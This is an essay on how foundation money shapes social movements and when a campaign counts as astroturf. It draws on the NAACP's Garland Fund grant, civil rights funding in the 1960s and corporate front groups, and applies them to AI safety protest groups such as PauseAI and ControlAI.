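# Foundation funding of social movements and the astroturf problem for AI safety activism

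## What foundation money does to movements, and what counts as astroturf

Charitable foundations, and the wealthy people behind them, fund organizations that protest, lobby or campaign for change. American sociologists have argued since the 1970s about what this money does. Some hold that movements barely get started without it, and others that it channels people's anger into orderly nonprofits. The debate has recently extended to groups that campaign about the risks of artificial intelligence. These groups are small, and their potential donors are very rich.

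Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025) describes the main groups. PauseAI, founded in 2023 by the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, is a network of local groups that wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems. It has a small budget and has mostly held small protests outside company offices. Stop AI, founded in 2024, protests by blocking doors. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, buys advertising and asks British legislators to sign a statement on extinction risk, but holds no demonstrations.

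Much of the money in AI safety comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also makes grants to other groups. Both fund the press too. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and FLI funds its publisher, as the article discloses. This funding doesn't show that the big donors pay for every protest, and ControlAI's published plan devotes more than 500 words to criticizing Open Philanthropy.

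Opponents point to the fortunes behind these groups and the small crowds they draw, and call them astroturf, meaning fake grassroots. The charge conflates who funds a group, who makes its decisions, and whether the funding is hidden. A donor can fund a group without making any of its decisions, or can openly make many of them. Here, a group counts as grassroots if its activity comes from members or volunteers who take part by choice and have some say in what it does, regardless of who funds it.

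### Rival accounts of what outside money does

Until the 1970s, most American sociologists explained movements by grievance, saying that people suffer, come to share a belief about the cause, and organize. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, doubted this because several studies had found little or no link between how deprived people were and whether they rose up. They were willing to assume that every society contains enough discontent to supply a movement. In their view, a movement depends on someone organizing that discontent and finding the resources to do it.

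Their reasoning starts from a puzzle the economist Mancur Olson posed in 1965. A movement seeks collective goods, such as a new law, which people enjoy whether or not they helped to win them. A self-interested person will therefore leave the work to others. Someone has to make taking part easier or reward it, and organizers who do this full time need salaries. The salaries often come from what McCarthy and Zald call conscience constituents, supporters who do not stand to gain directly from the movement's success but tend to have more to give. In a 1973 study, the two sociologists had already traced part of the surge in new movement organizations in the 1960s to increased giving by individuals, foundations, churches, businesses and government.

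McCarthy and Zald's example of the process is the campaign for Medicare, the US health insurance program for the elderly. The bill was already before Congress, and the American Medical Association had claimed that old people were not complaining about their care. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO union federation then organized old people. The elderly did need money for medical care, but that need had not led them to organize themselves. McCarthy and Zald treat this as a fairly ordinary movement, though a suspicious reader could call it fake.

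McCarthy and Zald also saw drawbacks in relying on conscience constituents. They call these supporters fickle because their wide interests draw them to other causes. An organization made up only of such people also has less legitimacy, since it is hard to speak for a group when none of its members has joined. AI safety is an odd fit for this scheme because, if the warnings are right, everyone is a beneficiary, including the donors. But a handful of donors and staff who speak for all of humanity still have to explain what gives them the mandate to do so.

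Piven and Cloward (1977), in *Poor People's Movements*, studied four American movements and reached nearly the opposite view. The cases were the movements of the unemployed and of industrial workers in the 1930s, and the civil rights and welfare rights movements after the Second World War. They argue that poor people win concessions through disruption, such as mass strikes and civil disobedience, and that moments of disruption are rare and short, and organizers cannot create them. Yet organizers, they write, spend those moments building permanent membership organizations: "when workers erupted in strikes, organizers collected dues cards."

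Piven and Cloward argue that a permanent organization needs a steady supply of resources, and that its poor members cannot supply enough or force the powerful to keep supplying it. So the organizers turn to elites. In a crisis, elites find an organization useful because it gives them someone to negotiate with and draws people off the streets and into meeting rooms. Once the unrest fades, the elites lose interest. Most of the organizations then collapse, and the rest survive by becoming more useful to their funders than to the people they claim to represent. This can happen without anyone being corrupt, and Piven and Cloward think the organizers sincerely believed they were slowly gaining power.

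Critics accused Piven and Cloward of worshipping spontaneity. In the preface to the paperback edition, they conceded that the industrial unions had lasted and had protected workers' interests, but attributed this to the workers' unusual position in mass production. In *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, Jenkins (1983) judged them right that disruption works and can happen without formal organization, but wrong that formal organization must prevent it. That judgment has held up fairly well. *Organizational Issues*, a set of University of Wisconsin lecture notes, reports that the long debate of the 1980s reached a similar conclusion. The taming effect exists, but organizations sometimes help their side win anyway, and the result depends on the movement and the organization.

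The two accounts differ on timing, which can be checked. Money should arrive before the protests if resources cause movements, and after them if protests attract money, as J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found for the Black civil rights movement. A group accused of being a donor's invention also has a better defense if its protests came before the money.

Suzanne Staggenborg's 1988 study examined professionalization, the replacement of volunteers by paid staff with careers in the movement. She used documents and interviews with activists to reconstruct the histories of thirteen national and local abortion-rights organizations in the United States. According to *Organizational Issues*, she found that the people who start movement organizations are a different type from the professionals who later maintain them. The professionals tend to bring in formal membership lists, voting rules and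 governance structures. Groups organized this way remain stable when conditions turn against them and find it easier to work in coalitions. They also shift towards institutional tactics, meaning lobbying and lawsuits more than street protest.

This falls between the two older theories. *The Pro-Choice Movement* (Staggenborg 1995) credits the movement's creation to a small group of activists who built on the momentum of other 1960s causes. Paid staff did not start it but helped keep it alive. The evidence is narrow, covering thirteen organizations from one movement, and that movement won its central demand, legal abortion, in 1973. Defending a court victory may require lawyers and lobbyists, whoever funds the work. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012), another study of the same movement, associates the movement's professionalization with survival but also with fewer new tactics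 and strategies.

### How money changes a movement

The most obvious effect of foundation money is on which groups survive. A group that wins a grant hires staff, one of whom learns to raise more money, while the groups that lose still depend on volunteers working evenings and weekends. A few years later, the movement consists mostly of the kind of group that donors like, even if no group has changed its positions. Sociologists call this philanthropic channeling, the steering of a movement towards moderate goals, tactics and organizations because donors prefer to fund them. It is hard to detect from inside any single organization, since its members can truthfully say that nobody told them what to do.

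Applying for grants can change a group's goals more directly. A director who needs a grant reads what the foundation funds and writes a proposal to match. If the grant comes through, the staff work on what the proposal promised and spend less and less time on demands that no donor wanted to fund. After some years, the group stops mentioning those demands when it describes itself. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis uses the term "movement capture" for cases where funders use their money to bring about such a change. Competition between groups can also narrow their goals. McCarthy and Zald expected groups in crowded movements to specialize, because each new group has to find a purpose that older groups have not already claimed.

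A group with a payroll also has more to lose from an arrest or an ugly headline, and a foundation has its own reputation to protect. So the funded group drops some tactics before anyone objects to them. US tax law also steers funded groups away from lobbying. A 501(c)(3) nonprofit can take tax-deductible gifts but may lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. Donors who want the deduction give to 501(c)(3)s, so a movement that depends on them can end up with plenty of reports and public education but too few people to lobby for a bill.

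Activists sometimes choose cautious tactics without any pressure from donors. According to PauseAI, Stop AI's founders started their group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them carry out illegal actions, a dispute that volunteers can have without foundations being involved. The dispute still matters to donors because of the radical flank effect, which is the effect, helpful or harmful, that a movement's radicals have on support for its moderates. Radicals may make the moderates seem more reasonable to deal with, or they may discredit the whole cause. Transformer reports that OpenAI locked down its offices in November 2025 over threats from a person with links to Stop AI. PauseAI's US branch responded that it had never worked with Stop AI and stressed its own commitment to nonviolence.

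Money also changes who leads. McCarthy and Zald predicted that a larger income would bring a larger and more professional staff, and that a large enough movement would support whole careers, with people moving from one organization to the next. Fund-raising, accounting and lobbying require skills that a good street organizer may lack. Donors sometimes get their leaders more directly through incubation, in which an existing organization starts a new group inside itself and supplies its first staff and money. The risk is co-optation, in which the interests a movement set out to challenge win over its leaders or organizations. This can happen without bribery, because a director whose next job will probably depend on the same few funders has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and may never notice acting on it.

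It is unclear how much paid organizers weaken volunteer activism. Kleidman (1994) sorted earlier research on them into three patterns, only one of which was professionals eroding volunteer activism. In *Replacing Members with Managers*, Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner (2011) examined the fear that advocacy groups with staff and no members were pushing out groups with members, and described the relation between the two as mutualism.

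Foundation money also affects whom a movement's leaders answer to. Members who dislike a decision can vote against it, stop turning up or stop paying, but it takes many of them to bring an organization down. One large donor can do so by ending its funding. The donor also sees the budget and progress reports, while supporters who only mail in small checks have, as McCarthy and Zald point out, no direct way to judge what their money pays for. The organization therefore learns to satisfy whoever can check its work. Each donor has less influence when there are several, unless they all talk to one another and want the same things. A long grant with few conditions also reduces a donor's influence.

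Foundation money also pays for offices and lawyers and helps groups survive a bad year, so these effects are not enough reason to refuse it. They are reasons to ask who makes a group's decisions, which is a separate question from whether the group is astroturf.

### Paid grassroots

The word astroturf comes from business lobbying. Lloyd Bentsen, then a US senator, used it in 1985 for the large volume of constituent mail that the insurance industry had prompted. The fullest study of the industry that grew up around such mail is *Grassroots for Hire* (2014) by Edward Walker, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Walker found 712 US consulting firms, in existence at some point between 1990 and 2004, that offered to mobilize the public for paying clients. He surveyed the surviving firms in 2010 and interviewed representatives of twenty. According to an appendix to the book,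 174 of the 444 publicly traded companies on the 2007 Fortune 500 list were clients of a grassroots lobbyist in 2010. In *Grass Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America* (2012), Walker put the industry's size at a billion dollars a year.

Walker finds that people use "astroturf" for three different faults. The first is that participants took payment or acted under threat. For example, one advertisement offered $20 an hour to attend a rally against Time Warner Cable and told recruits not to speak to the press. The second is that participants don't believe or understand what they are saying, or never said it at all. In 2009, for instance, an employee of a consulting firm with an energy client sent a Virginia congressman forged letters from constituents. The third is that the campaign conceals an elite sponsor behind an appearance of wide support. Makers of flame-retardant chemicals did this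 through Citizens for Fire Safety, a front group, which is an organization that a sponsor sets up or controls while hiding its own role from the public or from the group's partners.

Walker found that consultants mainly look for people who already agree with the client and make it easy for them to speak up, so the support is usually real, even though consultants organize it. He worries more about unequal political voice, because consultants prefer to contact people who are already politically active. He also argues that a wealthy patron isn't enough to make a campaign fake, since grassroots organizations of all types tend to need outside patrons.

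His opening case involves both sincere support and industry backing. In 2010 the US Department of Education proposed to cut off federal student aid to colleges whose graduates could not comfortably repay their loans. A group called Students for Academic Choice gathered about 32,000 signatures against the rule. One of its leaders, Dawn Connor, was training as a veterinary technician at a for-profit college in Wisconsin, liked the college and was glad to go to Washington to defend it. But representatives of for-profit colleges had come up with the idea for the group, and their trade association supplied its website and first resources. Connor told a reporter about the industry's role and said the association was now "taking the training wheels off."

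Working Families for Wal-Mart went further. The retailer set it up in December 2005, when unions were running two national campaigns against the company, and the public relations firm Edelman ran it without at first disclosing its role. Wal-Mart described itself as the group's largest financial backer, but it later emerged that it was the only one. Half of the steering committee had direct or indirect financial ties to the company. Canvassers collected contact details from shoppers in Atlanta and Denver, some of whom told a journalist that they had not heard about the company's funding. The group also wrote to Wal-Mart's suppliers, who had obvious reasons not to refuse. By May 2006 it claimed 100,000 members. That autumn the press revealed that the group was behind a travel blog presented as the work of two ordinary fans touring the stores in a motor home. One of the writers was the sister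 of an Edelman employee. In 2007 Wal-Mart moved what remained of the group into its public relations department.

Walker concludes that deceptive campaigns tend to fail. He contrasts Wal-Mart with Canadian National, a railway that wanted to buy a line around Chicago despite fierce suburban protest, and attributes the railway's success to open sponsorship and to allies who had their own reasons to support it. *The Industry Behind Turbotax's Astroturfing* (Walker, 2014) makes the same point about Intuit, the maker of tax software, after the news organization ProPublica revealed that consultants had recruited community leaders to oppose free tax filing. There is some reason not to rely heavily on this conclusion, because deceptive campaigns that nobody exposes are never counted among the failures. The students' campaign also fits the theory poorly. The draft rules would have penalized 16 percent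 of for-profit colleges and the final ones about 5 percent, although the industry's multimillion-dollar lobbying may explain most of that change.

### Four tests

Astroturfing means presenting a campaign as the spontaneous action of ordinary people while hiding the sponsor who organizes or directs it. Four questions help apply this definition to a particular group.

1. Does the group hide its sponsor? US federal law does not require advocacy organizations to disclose their donors, so silence is common and proves little. A false answer to a direct question proves more. It also matters who is in the dark, since a group may be frank with reporters and leave its own volunteers or coalition partners uninformed.
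2. Who sets the demands? It helps to know whether the group held its position before the money came, and whether it has ever taken a position that its donor disliked.
3. Do real people take part by choice? Forged letters and hired crowds fail outright. Employees and suppliers are a harder case, because they may agree with the company and be afraid of it at the same time.
4. Would the group survive the sponsor's exit? Other income counts here, and so do volunteers who would carry on without any.

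A group is astroturf if a hidden sponsor writes its demands, even when every participant is sincere. A group that would merely close without its main donor is dependent, as many honest charities are. Dependence is a weakness and a reason to watch who makes the decisions, but it doesn't make a group fake. Students for Academic Choice had willing participants and demands that came from the industry. Its backing was easy to discover, but the group left it out when it presented itself to the public. That makes it close to a front group, though a less brazen one than Wal-Mart's.

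The Tea Party is the best-known American case of a movement that had both wealthy sponsors and voluntary local support. This conservative movement arose in 2009 in opposition to the new Obama administration, and its opponents soon dismissed it as the creation of billionaires. They were partly right, since national organizations with very rich backers, including Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks, promoted the protests and trained activists. For *The Tea Party and the Remaking of Republican Conservatism* (2012), the political scientists Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson attended local meetings and interviewed members in Massachusetts, Virginia and Arizona. They estimated that the country had about a thousand local groups, run by volunteers who were mostly older, middle-class people and had joined of their own accord.

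Many Tea Party members also disagreed with the sponsors about Social Security and Medicare. The members valued these benefits, which they felt they had earned by working, while the national organizations wanted to cut or privatize such programs. But those organizations had offices in Washington and access to reporters and politicians, and they spoke for the Tea Party there without having to win a vote in any local group.

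## Donors and the Black civil rights movement, 1920s to 1970s

Historians still argue about whose idea the civil rights movement's most famous lawsuit was. They have to work from minutes, letters and account books, whereas researchers studying the Tea Party could ask its members and learn that they disagreed with their sponsors about Medicare. In 1930 a foundation run mostly by white radicals promised the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) the largest gift in its history, to pay for a series of lawsuits. That campaign led in 1954 to *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that states may not segregate public schools by race. In the 1960s the movement turned to street protest, and much richer foundations began to pay for parts of it. Historians of those years disagree about whether foundation money caused the protests or was a response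 to them.

### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

For its first two decades, the NAACP focused mainly on lynching. It investigated killings, published pamphlets and lobbied Congress, where an anti-lynching bill passed the House by a two-thirds vote but failed in the Senate. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, a case about twelve Black men in Arkansas who had been sentenced to death with a mob present. The Supreme Court held that a trial dominated by a mob is not fair. The NAACP did this work with very little money. According to *The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis 2019), no foundation and no donor of $1,000 or more had given to it before 1922, because wealthy people thought it too radical. Five foundations, including Rockefeller and Carnegie, supported the more cautious National Urban League.

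Charles Garland, the NAACP's first big donor, was a Harvard undergraduate who refused an inheritance of about a million dollars in 1920 and told newspapers that private property caused most of the country's unhappiness. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept the money and give it to a board that would spend it on radical causes. The American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund, opened in 1922. Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, puts the original sum at about $14 million in today's money, and the stock market nearly doubled it by the end of the decade. The fund was still far smaller than the $575 million that Rockefeller's foundations had already given away.

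Garland told the directors not to use promises or conditions to control the policy of any group they funded, and at first they complied. Their earliest grants to the NAACP were $2,500 in 1922 and $865.50 a few months later. The money expanded the NAACP's existing campaign for the anti-lynching bill by paying for publicity, including full-page newspaper advertisements.

Francis argues that the Garland Fund later did the opposite, turning the NAACP away from fighting racial violence and towards education when its Black leaders did not want the change. She explains this as "movement capture", borrowing a term from economics, where "capture" describes companies gaining control over the agencies meant to regulate them. Francis expects movement capture when an organization is young and funders are scarce, or when its finances are shaky. Both were true of the NAACP in the late 1920s.

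Her broadest evidence comes from the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940. She read them all, eleven meetings a year, and counted how often the directors discussed racial violence, education, labor and voting. She used key words such as "lynching" and "schools", but checked each one in context, so she did not count "union" as labor when it meant a marriage. Racial violence was the most discussed topic in every year up to 1931, while education hardly came up until discussion of it rose sharply after that.

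The count shows that the board's business changed soon after the grant, but it can't show why, because any board with funding for school lawsuits would have school lawsuits to discuss. Francis looks for the reason in the Fund's own papers.

In May 1929 Morris Ernst, a lawyer and the Fund's treasurer, complained to the other directors that hardly any of their projects excited them. Ten days later the board stopped taking applications and limited itself to projects that its own members or committees sponsored. The committee responsible for Black Americans consisted of Ernst, the journalist Lewis Gannett and James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader who was the Fund's only Black director.

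Johnson had told the Fund in 1924 what he thought it should pay for. He put the campaign against lynching first and a legal defense fund for more cases like *Moore* second. Help for Black industrial workers and farmers came next, and a fairer share of public school money came last. The plans that the committee drew up after 1929 had other priorities, and they shrank as the Fund's money did. Francis's account gives these stages:

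| Date | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 1929 | $294,000 to $314,000 proposed | Equal rights in schools, voting, railroads and juries, with $10,000 for work on lynching |
| Spring 1930 | $100,000 approved | Lawsuits over schools, segregated railroad cars, juries and housing |
| 1933 | $20,000 requested, half of it approved | Schools and interstate transport |
| 1934 | The same $10,000 | Schools only |

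Anti-lynching work was the smallest item in the 1929 budget and did not appear in the 1930 budget. The nineteen-page memorandum for the 1930 plan mentioned the NAACP's work on racial violence only twice, and one of those mentions was meant to show that the NAACP got good results for its money.

Francis's most vivid evidence is a set of letters from March 1930. Ernst scolded Walter White, the NAACP official preparing the budget, for taking too long. White complained to Johnson that earlier memoranda had already covered the costs. Johnson replied that Ernst might have something unstated in mind, probably the "legalistic" plans, "but you ought to make ours." White then asked Ernst to say exactly what he wanted and promised to supply it. When White sent the draft on March 28, he added that he had "no pride of authorship." Francis reads White's slowness as quiet resistance and calls the Fund's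 role ghostwriting.

White was clearly writing to suit the donor, but none of the passages that Francis quotes from these letters mentions schools. The cases White had ready to file included challenges to all-white primary elections in Texas and Virginia. He may have been fed up with a vague, impatient donor without objecting to the plan's subject. The 1930 plan also still addressed criminal justice in part, since one of the four targets the Fund approved was the exclusion of Black jurors, which directly affected trials like the one in *Moore*.

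If Francis is right about the ghostwriting, though, a law requiring groups to publish their donors would not have revealed who chose the demands. The Fund announced its gift, so anyone could find out who was paying, but the plan went to the Fund's board as though the NAACP had thought of it.

### Did the NAACP want the school campaign anyway?

Witt, a legal historian at Yale, has argued for years with Francis about these documents. In his reading, the interest in schools began with the NAACP. In November 1924, W. E. B. Du Bois, the editor of its magazine, *The Crisis*, asked the Fund for money to study unequal schools in the South. The next month, almost five years before the committee wrote its first plan, Johnson argued to Baldwin that help for Black schools would bring Black workers more quickly into "the industrial and labor world."

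Francis answers that Du Bois championed many causes and was losing influence inside the NAACP, which he left in 1934. Du Bois was also angry that the final plan gave nothing to *The Crisis*, his magazine. He had long distrusted white philanthropies that insisted on working alongside Black organizations instead of handing over the money. Francis allows that Du Bois may have wanted a campaign for the schools without wanting a foundation involved in running it. Witt points out that Du Bois supported the 1930 proposal with a twelve-page memorandum. The two accounts are compatible, since Du Bois seems to have written the memorandum around January and complained about the exclusion of his magazine in June.

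The Fund was also an unlikely sponsor for a campaign in the courts, because its directors had watched judges jail labor leaders and break strikes by injunction. They spent most heavily on radical newspapers and colleges for workers, and much of that spending went badly. A socialist daily folded within months of receiving $55,000. Witt calculates that about 5 percent of the Fund's money went to Black organizations and 3 percent to the lawsuits. Baldwin, who dominated the board, thought that racial prejudice was a tool of class exploitation and opposed the grant, which passed by six votes to five.

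Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, describes the losing side as Communists and their sympathizers, who wanted the money to go to groups that treated Black southerners as a colonized people with a right to self-determination. Garland later objected that the NAACP was not radical enough. The funder that supposedly captured the NAACP was therefore divided, and a bare majority of its board approved a plan that an NAACP leader had helped write.

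The plan's supporters described it in terms of labor to win that majority. White wrote in 1930 that it would put Black workers on an equal basis with white ones. According to *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (2025), Johnson and White also argued that Black Americans did not dare to organize and that "mere money" could do little about it, but that an NAACP campaign might create an atmosphere in which they would dare. Witt takes these arguments as sincere and concludes that the school lawsuits grew out of a serious theory about how to build an interracial labor movement. But a sensible applicant would have made the same arguments to directors who cared about unions, and because the only copy is addressed to the funder, it is hard to tell whether Johnson and White believed them.

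Francis's footnotes contain some of the better evidence against her argument. The decision to begin with unequal school funding appears in a synopsis that Johnson wrote in June 1930, just after the Fund approved the grant. Charles Hamilton Houston, the former law school dean who joined the NAACP as its full-time lawyer in 1934, made the last change, from schools and transport to schools alone, because he thought $10,000 could not support two national campaigns. White had protested a year earlier when the Fund dropped other issues that the NAACP cared about, but by then the stock market crash had already caused most of the cuts. The Fund eventually paid barely $30,000 of the $100,000 it had promised.

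Francis anticipates the reply that the NAACP was being strategic, but she thinks it leaves out race. She argues that a poor Black organization in 1930 could not bargain with rich white funders as an equal, and that historians who call the outcome a shared strategy have taken the foundation's paperwork as proof of what Black leaders wanted. Her warning about the evidence is fair. The Fund held three of the five seats on the joint committee that oversaw the grant, and one of the NAACP's two members, Johnson, also sat on the Fund's board. The NAACP's members therefore had reason not to put all their objections in writing.

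Witt used to argue that the NAACP had co-opted the Fund. In 2025 he called the question of who co-opted whom less interesting than how the groups around the Fund changed one another, which he called "mutual remaking." In his account, Black organizations learned about organizing from the industrial unions, and the unions learned how much white workers' racism stood in their way. That may well be true of the wider circle of groups, but it doesn't settle Francis's narrower question of whether the NAACP would have put schools ahead of fighting lynching if someone had offered it the same money for either.

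In 1924 the NAACP's leaders ranked schools last among their goals, and the donor agreed to fund the bottom of the list but not the top. This is a weaker claim than capture, because schools were already one of the NAACP's goals, but the donor still influenced what the movement did for the next two decades. Francis notes that the NAACP kept pressing Congress for an anti-lynching law in the 1930s, though it devoted less of its money and staff to the effort.

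Her claim that *Brown* would never have happened without the Garland Fund is too strong. The grant helped enlarge the legal department from which Thurgood Marshall created the NAACP Legal Defense Fund in 1940. But $30,000 did not pay for twenty years of litigation, and a group that had already won *Moore* would probably have gone back to court even without Garland's money.

The Fund's change of policy in 1929 looks worse than any single letter. Witt also concludes that the Fund's structure determined its grants, because committees had almost complete control in their own fields and more and more money went to projects that insiders sponsored. In *What Money Can Do*, Dudziak (2025) hopes that today's wealthy will not use the Fund as a template. She prefers the example of Charles Feeney, who gave away a fortune without a master plan, which is close to what Garland had originally asked for.

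### Militants and the income of moderates

Victories in court did not end segregation. According to *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), a report by the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy (NCRP), there had been few favorable decisions by 1959, those few were laxly enforced, and Congress showed no sign of passing a strong law. Southern chairmen could hold bills in committee, and southern senators could filibuster them. The sit-ins of 1960, the Freedom Rides and the mass marches followed. Urban riots and the call for Black Power came in the second half of the decade.

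Many people at the time thought that the militants were hurting the cause. To check this, the sociologist Herbert Haines collected figures on the outside income of seven organizations for his 1984 article, *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan 1990), a review of Haines's later book on the subject, lists the sources he counted: individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations, the government, and miscellaneous bodies such as fraternal groups.

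The seven organizations covered most of the movement's range. The National Urban League, the Southern Regional Council, the NAACP and its former legal arm, the Legal Defense Fund, were the most cautious. Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference used mass protest but maintained relations with white liberals. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) moved from sit-ins to Black Power during the 1960s.

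*Organizational Issues* reports that Haines found rising income between 1950 and 1970, both for the movement as a whole and for the moderates in particular, even as the movement grew more radical. If militancy had frightened off white supporters, the moderates' income should have stalled or dropped. Haines inferred a positive radical flank effect, in which disruption creates a threat and people who fear it start to fund the moderates.

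Funding varied greatly between organizations. *Organizational Issues* charts it by year from 1952 to 1970, on a scale that reaches $3.5 million for the other six organizations and $16 million when the Urban League is included. A total for the whole movement therefore depends heavily on the League, which was at the movement's most respectable end. The big foundations had favored the League in the 1920s, while the Garland Fund's directors had disdained it for its ties to capitalists.

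Wealthy donors avoided the NAACP in the 1920s because they found it too radical, but it later came to be seen as moderate. Minkoff (1995), who sorted Black organizations by type, gives it as an example of institutional advocacy, meaning the use of routine channels to influence those in power, and classes SNCC and the Black Panthers as protest groups. Haines's theory predicts, among other things, that a group can come to seem moderate without changing its views if enough others take positions to its left. Donors who had once compared the NAACP with the Urban League could now compare it with the Panthers.

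Other causes could have produced the same rise in income. Donors might have moved their money from the radicals to the moderates, though Haines's figures count against this as a full explanation, because the movement's total income grew as well. It is harder to rule out prosperity, or sympathy for peaceful marchers shown on television being beaten by police, which is a very different motive from fear of violent protesters. Both would have raised income in the same years as militancy was increasing.

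According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 percent of the Ford Foundation's domestic program spending in 1965 to 40 percent in 1970. The riots took place in those years, which fits Haines's argument. But the foundation also got new leadership in that period, and its program staff were pushing to support racial justice more openly. Ford was so large that a change in its personnel could look like a change in the attitude of rich Americans.

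Haines later argued in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* that radicalism also helped moderates achieve many of their goals. The effect on moderates' income is easier to test than the effect on their goals, because donors leave records. But the evidence covers only one movement over two decades, and researchers cannot observe how it would have fared without the radicals, so later researchers have turned to experiments on flank effects.

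### Protest first, then grants

In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared newspaper reports of movement events with records of elite funding. They asked whether professional organizations and outside money had started the movement, and whether the money had then co-opted or channeled it.

*Organizational Issues* summarizes their finding that donors did not start the movement, since protest grew first and the money came afterwards. Funding fell again after 1973, when the disruption had already died down. This pattern fits poorly with McCarthy and Zald's theory and better with that of Piven and Cloward, who expected elites to lose interest once the unrest was over.

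The grants went mostly to moderate organizations, and increasingly so after the mid-1960s. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the money "channeled" the organizations in a more moderate direction. Grants may have done this by determining which groups survived. But a foundation can also change a group it already supports by rewarding some projects and letting others lapse. This is closer to what Francis says happened in 1930.

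Tax law may have added to the tilt towards litigation. Witt discusses the law professor David Pozen's argument that changes since 1969 have pushed foundations towards litigation by giving it clearer tax advantages than other ways of seeking change. Witt doubts this, because a movement that needs lawsuits and marches in a fixed proportion will have more to spend on both if lawsuits become cheaper. Only a movement that treats the two as substitutes will shift towards the courts. Witt does accept that a tax advantage could help one faction when activists disagree about the proportion. His argument also requires the group to have other money it can move, since a group funded entirely by litigation grants has nothing to transfer to marches.

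Jenkins and Eckert also found limits to the channeling. Some donors funded groups known to be militant, and seemed to Jenkins and Eckert to want to help these groups rather than moderate them. The funding also did not appear to distract the wider movement from Black Power's more radical agenda. Foundations could influence what their grantees did, but had little influence over people who never applied for grants.

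According to Francis, Robert Allen argued in 1969 that the Ford Foundation had used its money to "tame" the militant group CORE and turn it from Black Power towards Black capitalism. Grant records can't settle whether he was right, because a grant made out of sympathy looks the same in them as one made to moderate the recipient. It would help to know whether CORE's program changed before or after the money came, and whether similar groups that took no foundation money changed in the same way.

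James Forman of SNCC rejected the saying that whoever pays the piper calls the tune, and maintained that "you can put radical policies up front and stick to them" and still raise money. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*, an essay that quotes him, argues instead that SNCC was exactly the kind of group that funders could influence, because it was always short of money and, by Forman's own admission, thought only about short-term objectives. Forman may be right that SNCC kept its policies, but its constant shortage of money suggests that it lost some funding by doing so.

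### What the timing of grants can prove

Jenkins and Eckert's result refutes the idea that foundation grants created the protest wave of the 1960s, but it depends on the starting year. Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003), in *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, point out that earlier studies of protest events, including Jenkins and Eckert's, covered only the years between 1955 and 1980. The Garland Fund promised money to the NAACP 25 years before that period began. If the school lawsuits encouraged later protesters, some outside money did precede the protest, though the amount was small and went to an existing organization. If the account starts in 1909, when the NAACP was founded, the activists again come before the donors.

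The prospect of a grant can also change a group before any money arrives. White rewrote the NAACP's plan in March 1930 because a grant was on offer, two months before the Fund approved anything, and most of the promised sum never came. A graph of grants against activity would show the NAACP turning to education before the grants began, and the payments would look too small to explain the change. The same problem arises whenever people read a foundation's guidelines before deciding what to campaign on. So the order of events is better evidence on whether donors created a movement than on whether they steered it.

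Protest and grants may also share a cause. Jenkins and colleagues extended the series to fifty years and found more Black protest when government was divided, when northern Democrats were strong in Congress, and during the campaigns of Republican presidents in the 1950s, who had to worry about how segregation looked abroad during the Cold War. Protest was also more common when income inequality between Black and white people was greater, and less common when Congress had more Black members, presumably because people with a representative have less need to march. Several of these conditions could also have encouraged foundations, which may become bolder about civil rights when the federal government is sympathetic to the cause, regardless of the level of protest.

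The protest counts are also imperfect, because they depend on what newspapers chose to print. Oliver and colleagues (2022), in *Black Protests in the U.S.*, observe that the Black movement continued after the victories of the 1960s but appeared in the news much less. Some of the apparent decline in protest before the fall in funding could be a decline in reporting. This matters less for the rise in protest. Newspapers may have missed small protests in the 1950s, but that would mean protest began even earlier than the counts suggest, which would strengthen the case that donors did not start it.

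Comparing counties avoids some of the problems with comparing years, because the same elections and the same Cold War affected every county. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty Spending* (2020) describes a study in which three social scientists compared how much counties received from the federal anti-poverty program of the 1960s. Counties with an active civil rights movement received almost 50 percent more than counties without one, and those with more active movements received more. This supports the view that protest attracts money but doesn't prove it, since a county with a strong movement might also have had more people who knew how to apply for a federal grant.

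None of these studies can show how the movement would have developed without donors. The moderate organizations might have folded, leaving SNCC dominant, or they might have gone back to their members for money and listened to them more. Jenkins and Eckert observed that the funded organizations became more moderate, but organizations that relied on members' dues might have done the same after 1965, once the main civil rights laws had passed and lobbying and enforcement had become more useful than sit-ins.

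The closest comparison is the part of the movement that funded itself. Fincke's *Inspiration from Fundraising History* describes how organizers collected money in churches and at mass meetings. In Birmingham, working-class and poor Black residents gave about $312,000 over three years, in dollars from the time Fincke was writing. That is roughly $100,000 a year from people who could lose their jobs for joining the movement. It would not have kept a national office open for long, but a local campaign that relied on volunteers and met in churches did not need one.

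## Donors to climate and farmed-animal activism

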